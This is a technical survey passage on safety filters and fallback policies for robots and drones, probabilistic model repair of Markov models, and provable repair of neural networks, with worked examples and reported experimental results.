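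Suppose the average was 0 and the standard deviation 0.5 m/s², so that the 95% range was ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the average to 0.75 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability of a value within that range falls from 95% to 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the drone would stop relying on its model at that state.

Fisac and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **An untrained controller.** The learned controller started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. Near the floor the safe policy commanded full thrust, and the drone levelled off. After about 60 seconds of practice it roughly followed a path between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, without ever crashing. The frequent interventions slowed its learning, because data gathered under the safe policy reveal little about the learned one.
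- **A changing safe set.** The drone started with a range of ±1.5 m/s² and computed a new one from its first 10 seconds of data. The resulting safe set was too large. Measurements soon approached the edge of the new range, and the safe policy kept the drone away from the floor. A third set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second, and the interventions for lack of confidence stopped.
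- **A fan.** After 45 seconds someone switched on a fan near the floor, which the model did not include. With the confidence check, the drone retreated upward and stayed out of the airflow. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly.

The check in these experiments covers only the current state, so it does not guarantee safety for the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which needs the disturbance range to be right only along one contour of the value function between the current state and failure. For example, if the wet-road limit holds wherever the car's value is exactly 10 m, full braking there keeps the value from falling below 10 m, even if the limit is wrong elsewhere. However, calculating the probability that the range is right along a whole contour takes a lot of computation, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at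 once.

When confidence in its model drops, the drone also relies on a safe policy computed from that same model. This worked with the fan because the fan's effect weakened with height, so climbing was the right response. A car that detects the wet road at 50 m has no equivalent safe response.

### Fallbacks for robots that work from camera images

The 2016 agenda reported no work that combined fallback policies with detection of unfamiliar inputs. The drone's check compares measurements with a physical model of two variables. A robot that handles a bag of sweets has no such model, and its inputs are camera images. Since 2025, several groups have built fallbacks for robots like this using **world models**, which are networks that compress images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predict how an action will change it.

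Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, carried Hamilton-Jacobi reachability over to latent states. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin $m(z)$ of a latent state $z$. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, here entirely inside the world model) then approximates the solution of

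$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,m(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{ m(z),\; \max_{u}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes the calculation converge. On a simulated car with three state variables, the team could compare the result with an exact grid solution. From 250 states that the exact policy could save, the image-based policy saved 240, and a learned policy with access to the true state saved 246.

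The team then used the filter on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. The filter also worked on bags of other colours, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors.

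*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter with the combination that the agenda had missed. UNISafe uses several networks to predict the next latent state and treats a transition as unfamiliar when their predictions strongly disagree. It counts unfamiliar transitions as failures when it computes the value function, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them, which an alarm alone could not do.

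In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. However, UNISafe intervened more often. It overrode about 38% of actions, and 8% of its runs ended unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the earlier filter. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold from familiar data, so it limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed hazards.

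Disagreement can stay low when all the networks make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) therefore measures the world model's error directly, as the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one inferred from the next image. The filter draws a ball around each new prediction, with a radius that grows after large errors, and uses the lowest value inside the ball. Cao and Bansal tested it on a simulated car that enters a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The error rose at once, and the fallback steered the car past the obstacle, whereas the car crashed with the earlier filters, including UNISafe.

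The team also replayed recorded movements of a robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs with four different filters. When the images reached the filter ten steps late, the team's filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. The radius is adjusted by adaptive conformal inference, and a theorem about this method limits how often errors exceed the radius in the long run, whatever the distribution. With the settings of these tests, the share of errors above the radius lies within $17/T$ of the 20% target after $T$ steps, although the filter's upper limit on the radius weakens this guarantee. Even without that limit, the theorem only guarantees a share within ten percentage points of the target after 170 steps, or about 11 seconds at the robot's 15 decisions per second, and a throw can fail much sooner.

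Neither Nakamura and colleagues' filter nor UNISafe includes an opponent, since both use the world model's expected outcome. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) reintroduce one in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. Nobody can state limits on wind or friction in a latent space, so their opponent chooses the worst next state from a set of plausible predictions. Conformal prediction determines the size of this set, and a separate test excludes states unlike the training data, since an opponent that could choose impossible outcomes would make every action look unsafe. In tests with a robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

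A filter can also miss hazards because the latent state leaves them out. Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball and a block appears at random positions. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average. One filter used the planner's own latent state, which barely encodes the block even though the camera shows it. This filter accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, but 15.3% of those that were hazardous because of the block. It also blocked 30% of safe actions, and the planner reached only 39% of the reachable goals.

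A filter with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and blocked 16% of safe actions. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, the same as without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The 2% limit applies to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to actions proposed by a planner for future work.

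## Repairing probabilistic models to satisfy a logical property

Model repair changes a learned model until it satisfies a stated property, whereas filters and fallback policies leave a learned controller unchanged and override its actions when necessary. The model repair work that the 2016 agenda cites applies to models made of states and transition probabilities, which are far simpler to analyse than the weights of a neural network.

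### Markov models and PCTL

A **Markov chain** consists of a set of states and, for each pair of states $s$ and $s'$, a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. The next state depends only on the current one, and the probabilities leaving any state add up to 1. Engineers can estimate these probabilities by counting transitions in recorded data. If a car left state $s$ 200 times in recorded drives and went to $s'$ 50 of those times, the estimate of $P(s,s')$ is 0.25. A **Markov decision process** adds actions and usually rewards. In each state a policy picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Fixing the policy turns the process into a Markov chain.

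Engineers often write requirements for such models in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas limit the probability of a certain kind of run. In 2016, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, gave this example for a car that comes up behind a slower one:

$$P_{>0.99}\big[F\,(\text{changedLane} \lor \text{reducedSpeed})\big].$$

$F$ means "eventually", so the formula requires the car to change lanes or slow down at some point with probability above 99%. Other formulas include a deadline, such as "within ten steps". If every transition probability is a known number, a model checker finds the probability of reaching a set of states by solving a system of linear equations, one per state.

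### The repair problem

Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, defined the problem in 2011 for a chain whose transition matrix $P$ violates a formula $\varphi$. The engineer first decides which states are controllable and adds adjustments to the probabilities leaving them. The adjustments depend on parameters $v = (v_1, \dots, v_r)$ and form a matrix $Z(v)$. Each row of $Z$ sums to zero, so the probabilities leaving a state still add up to 1. A repair is a solution of

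$$\min_v\; g(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P + Z(v) \models \varphi, \qquad P(i,j) + Z(i,j) = 0 \;\text{ exactly when }\; P(i,j) = 0.$$

The last condition forbids adding or deleting transitions. The cost function $g$ is typically a weighted sum of squares, $w_1v_1^2 + \dots + w_rv_r^2$, with larger weights on the parameters the engineer prefers not to change.

One case study of model repair concerns an attack on the servers that translate web names into network addresses. The attacker floods a server with forged answers and succeeds when one of them carries the right identification number. The remedy is to send each query from a random port, so that the attacker has to guess the port as well. The number of ports is the model's only parameter, because the server's owner can't control the popularity of the requested names or the rate of other traffic. To keep the probability of a successful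 attack to at most 5%, the server needs 5 ports in the model with one query and 47 in the model with ten.

### Repairing a simulated die

A method by Knuth and Yao simulates a six-sided die by tossing a fair coin several times. Suppose the requirement is $P_{\le 1/8}[F\,(\text{die} = 1)]$, which a fair die violates.

To produce a 1, the first toss has to lead to the half of the chain that contains the faces 1, 2 and 3, which happens with probability $0.5 + v_1$. The second toss then has to lead towards the 1, with probability $0.5 + v_2$. The third toss produces the 1 with probability $0.5 - v_3$, and otherwise sends the chain back to the second toss. Let $q$ be the chance of eventually getting a 1 from the point just before the second toss. Then

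$$q = (0.5 + v_2)\big[(0.5 - v_3) + (0.5 + v_3)\,q\big].$$

Solving for $q$ and multiplying by the probability of the first step gives

$$f(v) = \frac{(0.5+v_1)(0.5+v_2)(0.5-v_3)}{1-(0.5+v_2)(0.5+v_3)}.$$

With no adjustments this is $0.125/0.75 = 1/6$, as it should be.

This calculation is an example of **parametric model checking**, which expresses the probability in a formula as a fraction of two polynomials in the parameters. Tools do it by eliminating states one at a time. To remove a state $s$, they replace every route from $i$ through $s$ to $j$ by a direct transition:

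$$P'(i,j) = P(i,j) + \frac{P(i,s)\,P(s,j)}{1 - P(s,s)}.$$

The denominator accounts for runs that stay in $s$ for several steps before leaving. Once only the start and end states remain, the transition between them is labelled with the fraction $f(v)$. The logical requirement becomes the inequality $f(v) \le 1/8$, and repair becomes a nonlinear program that minimises $g(v)$ subject to this inequality, with every $v_i$ strictly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

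Changing the probability of the second toss from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough, since $0.5 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.5 / (1 - 0.4 \cdot 0.5) = 0.1/0.8 = 1/8$. Changing either of the other two tosses instead also works but takes a larger change.

| What changes | Cost with equal weights | Cost with weights 10, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First toss, from 0.5 to 0.375 | 0.0156 | 0.156 |
| Second toss, from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.050 |
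| Third toss, chance of going back from 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.0278 | 0.028 |
| All three tosses, in the cheapest combination | 0.0058 | 0.018 |

The repair minimizes a weighted sum of squared changes, so several small changes give a smaller total than one large one. With equal weights, the optimal repair sets the three probabilities to 0.458, 0.444 and 0.530. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, it sets them to 0.488, 0.466 and 0.606, and the probability for the first toss hardly changes. The weights therefore determine which part of the model changes most.

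The formula mentions only face 1. If the probability for the second toss changes to 0.4, faces 1, 2 and 3 still have a total probability of 1/2, so 2 and 3 each rise from 1/6 to 3/16. An engineer who doesn't want this must add a requirement for the other faces.

### When repair fails

Suppose the engineer may adjust only the first toss and wants a 1 with probability at least 1/3. Then $f = (0.5+v_1)/3$, which reaches 1/3 only if the first toss always has the same outcome. Fixing the outcome would delete a transition, so no repair exists.

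Bartocci and colleagues give a less obvious case, a chain with one parameter in which the probability of the unwanted outcome is $(8v^2+2)/(4v^2+3)$. This probability is lowest in the unchanged model, where $v = 0$ and it equals 2/3, so no repair can satisfy a bound below 2/3. In larger problems, a solver's failure to find a repair does not prove that none exists, because such solvers search only near their starting point. The engineer then has to restart the search from a different point or prove separately that no solution exists.

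The other obstacle is size. In the study of the server attack, computing the fraction took less than a second for the model with 10 states and almost nine hours for the one with 14,992. Jansen, Junges and Katoen explain in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) that the fraction can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, a simple chain with $n$ parameters yields the product $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n)$, which has $2^n$ terms when multiplied out. Deciding whether suitable parameter values exist is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

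Newer methods avoid computing the fraction. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues first run an ordinary model checker to find the probability of failure from every state. Their program then picks a state, shifts some probability from its more dangerous successors to its safer ones, and repeats. They prove that no such step increases the risk from any state. On a model with 65,537 states, the method cut a robot's chance of entering a fatal cell from 13% to below 0.1% in a little over three minutes. Jansen and colleagues report that another method, which solves a series of linear approximations and checks each result, handles models with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) treats repair as a case of program synthesis, in which a tool fills the holes in an unfinished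 program. This approach could also allow repairs that change the structure of the chain.

### Repairing the model, the data or the reward

Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues brought this method to machine learning with a lane-changing controller, a Markov chain learned from simulated drives. The controller already satisfied the formula about changing lanes or slowing down. It failed a second requirement, that the car slow down with probability above 0.8. Parametric model checking turned this requirement into

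$$0.8 < 0.0001\,(1817 + 16700\,p + 9800\,q - 20000\,pq),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the adjustments. The solver returned $p = 0.3609$ and $q = 0.0601$. Without adjustments the probability is about 18%, so the cheapest repair more than quadruples it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of repair as a "small perturbation". A third requirement, that the car slow down with probability below 0.1, had no solution.

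For such cases Ghosh and colleagues proposed **data repair**, which changes the training data so that the learned model satisfies the property. In its simplest form, it removes as few records as possible. Each record gets a weight. The transition probabilities are estimated by counting, so each one is a rational function of the weights, and the same parametric model checking applies. With suitable weights, the retrained controller met the third requirement.

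*Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to Markov decision processes. Its first example is a 3 × 3 grid of radio sensors that pass a message from one corner to the opposite one. A sensor may ignore a message or try to forward it, and the requirement limits the expected number of forwarding attempts.

| Limit on expected attempts | Result |
|---|---|
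| 100 | The learned model already satisfies it |
| 40 | Repair lowers the probabilities of ignoring a message by 0.045 for one group of nodes and 0.04 for the rest |
| 19 | Model repair is infeasible |

For the limit of 19 they turned to data repair. In the example, 40% of the records of forwarding show a success and 60% a failure. If a failed record counts $p$ times as much as a successful one, the learned probability of success is

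$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6\,p}.$$

The solver returned $p = 0.00001$, which raises this probability from 40% to 99.9985%. It also reweighted the records of ignored messages at two nodes, which lowered the learned probability of ignoring a message from 50% to about 5%. A model trained on the reweighted data satisfies the limit.

**Reward repair** changes the reward that the policy optimizes. The general method multiplies the probability of every run that breaks a rule by $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the importance of the rule, and then estimates a new reward from the altered probabilities. With $\lambda = 10$, a violating run keeps less than 0.005% of its former weight relative to runs that obey the rule.

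In a simpler worked example, a car has to overtake a van and return to its lane. Ghosh and colleagues learned a reward from a demonstration, with weights of 0.38 for the lane, 0.29 for the distance from the nearest unsafe state and 1.21 for the goal. Under this reward, the best action directly behind the van is to drive on into it. They then looked for the smallest change in the weights that would make changing lanes worth more than driving on in that state. The repair raises the distance weight from 0.29 to 0.39, and the new policy changes lanes there. Both the old and new policies change lanes in the starting state, so test drives from the start might never have revealed the fault.

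More recent work replaces the logical rule with human judgement. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and add a learned correction. The correction comes from comparisons between runs of the policy trained on the current reward and runs of a reference policy. Training discourages corrections where the original reward already ranked the runs correctly. In tests with simulated preferences, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but it does not prove that the resulting policy obeys any particular rule.

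### Repairing a controller and repairing a description

The repair in the sensor example satisfies the requirement by discarding almost all the records of failed forwarding, but the radios that produced those records haven't changed. If a node succeeds 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it needs 2.5 attempts on average to pass a message on, while the repaired model predicts about one. The proof is correct for the repaired model, but it is not evidence that the actual network will need fewer attempts.

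A repair to a model improves the real system only if someone can make the corresponding change to that system. The owner of the server can open 47 ports, and the designer of a car can program it to slow down more often. For the sensor network, whether the repair that meets the limit of 40 is useful depends on why nodes ignore messages. If software decides when a node ignores a message, a programmer can lower that probability by 0.045. If nodes miss messages because of interference or weak batteries, the same change only makes the model's forecast more optimistic.

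In a small example from Pathak and colleagues, an object jumps at random between two places and a robot tries to catch it, but a catch at the second place is dangerous. Only the robot's movement probabilities have adjustable parameters. Shifting one of these probabilities by 0.2 reduces the chance of a dangerous catch from 1/2 to 4/9 for one starting position and leaves the object's movement unchanged.

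For numbers that the designer controls, it is enough that a good value exists. For facts about the world, the property should hold for every plausible value. With $v$ for the design and $u$ for uncertain facts in a range $R$, a sound repair has to satisfy

$$\exists v\;\; \forall u \in R:\quad M(v,u) \models \varphi.$$

The original definition has no $u$ because it treats the uncontrolled probabilities as exactly known. This assumption matters especially because the smallest repair usually lies right at the limit of the requirement. In the lane-changing example, the printed solution gives a probability of 0.79992, but the requirement was more than 0.8. In the die example, if each toss probability can be off by 0.01, setting the second toss to 0.4 means the chance of a 1 can reach 13.3%, above the limit of 12.5%. Setting it to 0.378 keeps the chance within the limit for all errors of that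 size.

### Limits on what a repair may change

The published methods include several protections against repairs that change too much. The fixed structure prevents a repair from deleting the transition to a failure, but the repair can still make that transition's probability negligible. In the repaired sensor data, forwarding fails only about once in 67,000 attempts. Ghosh and colleagues allow the user to set explicit bounds on each change, which is a stronger protection. A limit of 0.1 on the change in the forwarding probability would have ruled out that repair.

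A theorem by Bartocci and colleagues gives further protection by showing that the original and repaired chains are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest adjustment. Roughly, each chain can match every step of the other with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities. These errors accumulate from step to step, so the guarantee is weaker than both papers on machine learning suggest when they interpret it to mean that the probability of any path changes by at most $\varepsilon$. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives the bounds. Over $k$ steps, the probability of an event can differ by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is 0.65 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten steps. The probability of eventually reaching a goal can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps until the chain reaches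 the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable.

A small adjustment to a model's transition probabilities is evidence of a small effect only when runs are short. For example, suppose that at each step a machine succeeds with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise keeps waiting. It eventually succeeds half the time. Moving 0.0009 from success to failure changes the probabilities to 0.0001 and 0.0019, and the chance of eventual success falls to 5%. The machine waits 500 steps on average, and $0.0009 \times 500 = 0.45$ is exactly the drop in its chance of success.

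The safeguard for data repair is to drop only records that someone believes to be corrupt. Ghosh and colleagues intend the method for noisy data and let the user mark reliable records that must stay. However, the optimisation does not consider whether a record is accurate. It removes the records that prevent the model from satisfying the property, at the lowest total penalty, and these can be accurate records of real failures as well as faulty ones. The user therefore needs independent evidence that records are corrupt, such as a broken logging device, before the repair starts.

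When a parameter describes a fact about the world, an engineer can check the requirement over a range of values instead of changing the parameter. Jansen and colleagues describe parameter lifting, which lets an opponent choose the highest or lowest value of each uncertain parameter separately in every state. This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. If the requirement holds against the opponent, it holds for every value in the range. If it fails, that may be because the opponent used different values for the same parameter in different states, so the program splits the range and tries again. This works well for up to about 15 parameters.

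The transition probabilities can also come from a learned component, such as a network that estimates a patient's risk of death from clinical data. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, compute the worst result over a stated set of inputs, such as all patients under 18 or over 65. Their method combines a network verifier's description of the learned component with the chain's equations. The answer covers every patient in the set, provided the estimated risks are correct.

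Sampling can replace exact methods when they are too slow. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a model checker at randomly drawn parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results. With high confidence, the polynomial's error stays within a computed margin for all but a small share of parameter values. For two parameters, a quadratic polynomial, a share of 5% and 99% confidence, a standard bound requires 465 samples. The share is measured under the distribution from which the engineer drew the values, so if real conditions cluster in the excluded 5%, the guarantee does not cover them. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) looks for parameter values that violate several requirements at once, and its experiments use a uniform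 distribution, not one measured in deployment.

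## Repairing neural networks with a proof

A tool that repairs a Markov model can write the requirement as one fraction in a few adjustable probabilities. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights, and each weight affects the outputs for many inputs besides the faulty ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set four aims for a repair:

- **efficacy:** the repaired network is correct on every input in the repair set;
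- **generalisation:** it also improves on similar inputs outside that set;
- **locality:** it behaves as before on dissimilar inputs;
- **efficiency:** the computation finishes in reasonable time.

These methods prove efficacy, but generalisation and locality have to be measured. They find the smallest weight change that works in a chosen layer, which encourages locality but does not guarantee it. Drawdown, the usual measure of lost locality, is the fall in accuracy on a set of inputs dissimilar to the repaired ones.

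An engineer can instead retrain the network on the original data plus the inputs it gets wrong, but this is slow, and the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on those inputs alone, is faster but often damages what the network already did well. Neither method provides a proof about the resulting network.

### One weight, two effects

For inputs $x \ge 0$, Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network computes

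$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. Changing the weight on $x$ in the second unit from 1 to 2 makes the unit compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. The right-hand piece then has slope 1 instead of 0, and it begins at $x = 0.5$ instead of $x = 1$ because the unit switches on earlier.

Repair is hard because the boundary moves. Whenever it crosses an input, the formula for that input's output changes, so a solver has to search through combinations of on and off units. In an ordinary ReLU network, repairing even a single layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method by Goldberger and colleagues, which performs this search, could repair only three points of an aircraft network after running for a few days.

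Their solution is a **decoupled network**, which holds two copies of the weights. The activation copy determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output, and each of its units passes its value through exactly when the matching unit in the activation copy is on. The copies start out identical, so the network initially computes the same function as the original. The repair changes only the value copy, so the boundaries do not move.

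With the on/off states fixed, the output for any given input depends linearly on the weights of any one layer of the value copy. If $\Delta$ is the change in those weights, then

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size. A requirement such as "the score for squirrel is at least as high as every other score" becomes a list of linear inequalities in $\Delta$, and a linear program finds the smallest solution. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns together and break the linearity.

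### A repair by hand

The example network gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose the outputs should lie in $[-1, -0.8]$ and $[-0.2, 0]$. Let $\Delta_2$ be the change in the first unit's weight on $x$, $\Delta_3$ the change in the second unit's weight on $x$, and $\Delta_4$ the change in the second unit's constant. ($\Delta_1$ belongs to a unit that is on only for negative inputs.) At 0.5 only the first unit is on, and at 1.5 both are, so the requirements are

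$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2 \le -0.8,$$
$$-0.2 \le 1.5\,(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 - 1 \le 0.$$

The first line requires $\Delta_2$ to be between 0.6 and 1. With $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, the second line requires $1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$ to be at least 1.7. Raising $\Delta_3$ meets this with a smaller change than raising $\Delta_4$, because $\Delta_3$ is multiplied by 1.5. The smallest total change is therefore $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 = 1.7/1.5 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$. The new outputs are $-0.5 - 0.3 = -0.8$ and $-1 - 0.9 + 1.7 = -0.2$, both just inside their targets.

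With the same weights, an ordinary network would miss the target at 0.5, because its second unit would compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.13x - 1)$, switch on at about 0.47 and make the output −0.73. The decoupled network avoids this, but its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at $x = 1$, where the original network was continuous and gave −1. The smallest change in the weights can thus greatly change the network's behaviour between the repaired points.

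### From points to whole sets

A requirement can also cover infinitely many inputs, for instance that $-0.8 \le N'(x) \le -0.4$ for every $x$ in $[0.5, 1.5]$. The repair leaves the boundaries in place, so the network remains linear on $[0.5, 1]$ and on $[1, 1.5]$. A line segment stays within two limits if its endpoints do, so four checks are enough: at 0.5, at 1 from the left, at 1 from the right, and at 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these inputs **key points**. At 0.5 the requirement gives $\Delta_2 \ge -0.2$, and at 1 from the left it gives $\Delta_2 \le -0.2$. With $\Delta_2 = -0.2$ and no other change, the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which completes the repair.

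In higher dimensions, the key points are the corners of all the linear pieces inside the required set. For a set of dimension $n$ and a network with $m$ units, the number of pieces is typically of order $m^n$. With 300 units, this gives hundreds of pieces on a line, tens of thousands on a plane and trillions in five dimensions. A verifier can discard pieces that are certainly safe, but a repair has to constrain those too, because changing the weights could make them unsafe. In practice, the method handles lines and planes.

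The method also needs piecewise-linear units such as ReLU to cover whole sets. For a finite list of points, it also works with curved units if each curve is replaced with its tangent at the value from the activation copy. If the linear program has no solution, this proves that no change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network can meet the requirement.

### Three experiments against fine-tuning

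The first network was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which Sotoudeh and Thakur cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of those classes, but only 18.6% of 752 "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. After a repair on all 752, the network classified every one correctly, with a drawdown of 5.3 points. Two versions of fine-tuning also got all 752 right, with drawdowns of 13.4 and 15.4 points. The repair took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took between one and three hours.

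The 5.3 points are for the best layer Sotoudeh and Thakur tried. They picked it by its drawdown on the same 500 or so pictures, so an engineer who has to choose a layer in advance may do worse. Repairs to early layers reduced accuracy much more than repairs to late ones. The solver proved that no repair existed for two of the ten layers. The photographs have no common feature, so this experiment could not measure generalisation.

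**Digits in fog.** The second network read handwritten digits. It was 96.5% accurate on clean images and about 20% accurate on the same images with artificial fog. Each requirement covered a line from a clean image to its foggy version, so the network had to classify every blend of the two correctly. For 100 lines, there were 16,024 key points. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy rose on 10,000 foggy test images and fell on the clean versions.

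| Method | Gain in fog, 10 lines | Drawdown, 10 lines | Gain in fog, 100 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, second layer | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable repair, last layer | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

With few examples, provable repair did better on both measures. With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning run took less than two seconds, gained far more accuracy in fog than the last-layer repair, and lost less on clean images. But fine-tuning was unreliable. With 50 lines, the higher learning rate left the network's accuracy close to guessing. Fine-tuning also uses only sampled points on each line and provides no proof about the rest. The proof from provable repair covers 100 lines in a space of 784 dimensions, and even the best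 repaired network misclassified about a third of the other foggy images.

**Aircraft.** The third network, one of the 45 in ACAS Xu, violates a property that permits either of two advisories throughout a five-dimensional set of situations. A linear program cannot express an either-or requirement, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required, at each key point, whichever of the two advisories the faulty network had ranked higher. They repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the set, with more than 150,000 key points, in 21 seconds, but could do so only by changing the last layer.

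The repaired network correctly handled 5,176 of 5,466 other inputs that had violated the property, and it stayed correct on all of a separate set of 5,466 inputs that had been right before. Fine-tuning left 216 violations but caused errors on 650 of the inputs that had been right. It also raised errors on its own training sample from 3 to 181. The 290 violations that remained after the provable repair lie outside the ten slices, so the network still violates the property as a whole.

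### Retraining on the unsafe regions

Yang and colleagues cover the full five-dimensional sets by putting a verifier inside the training loop. Their exact analysis finds every region of the input set whose outputs are unsafe. The network is linear on each of these regions, so the worst outputs occur at the corners. Each corner $x$ becomes a new training example with a corrected output

$$\hat{y} = y + (1+\alpha)\,\Delta y,$$

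where $\Delta y$ is the shortest move out of the unsafe set and $\alpha$ is a small extra step. After training on the old and new examples together, the program repeats the analysis. It stops when no unsafe region remains and accuracy is above a chosen threshold. Nothing guarantees that this ever happens, but if it does, the last analysis is a proof for the entire input set.

The team trained 45 networks for HorizontalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, and checked three properties. Eleven networks violated at least one, and the loop repaired all eleven. Nine needed two or three rounds and less than a minute each. The slowest needed 14 rounds and 18 minutes. Accuracy rose by up to 2.25 points in ten networks and fell by 0.31 points in the eleventh. Repairing one property never broke another, probably because the properties concern widely separated situations.

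The corrected output is the nearest one that satisfies the property, which may not be the best advice. Suppose "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, but its score is 1.0 and the next lowest is 1.2. The correction raises the first score to just above 1.1 and lowers the second to just below 1.1. The property rules out one answer but doesn't determine which of the remaining four is right.

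A proof can also be about the wrong property. Yang and colleagues write that their controller issues the advisory with the *highest* score. But they adapted their properties for close encounters from networks that issue the advisory with the lowest score, and these properties require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. If both descriptions are correct, the repaired networks could satisfy the properties and still advise "clear of conflict" in front of an oncoming aircraft.

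In a second test, the team repaired controllers that land a simulated rocket on a moving barge. When the rocket tilts by 6 to 20 degrees and is turning further the same way, at least one of two thrust settings must push against the tilt. There were no correct actions to use as labels, so the program started practice landings from the corners of the unsafe regions and penalised every unsafe action. All 15 repairs, five for each of three controllers, ended with a proof after two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward improved in 11 of the 15, with changes ranging from −16.5% to +8.8%. Fixing one tilt direction sometimes broke the other, and the program then had to correct that in the next round.

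Some of the rocket's state variables have no natural limits. The analysis used the ranges that the original controller reached in training, so the proof assumes that later flights stay within them.

### Patches, fixed architectures and relaxed bounds

Decoupling doubles the number of weights and introduces jumps in the output. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object to these jumps and to the effect of weight changes on inputs far from the fault. Their tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small **patch network** for each faulty linear region.

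In their example, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output should lie between 0 and 2, and the network is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 3. All violations occur where both units are on and $f = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Adding $p = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ in that region makes the output $2x_1$, which stays between 0.4 and 2 there. (The patch printed in the paper, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, corrects $(1,1)$ but lowers the output at $(0.2, 0.4)$ from 0 to −0.3, which is outside the permitted range.)

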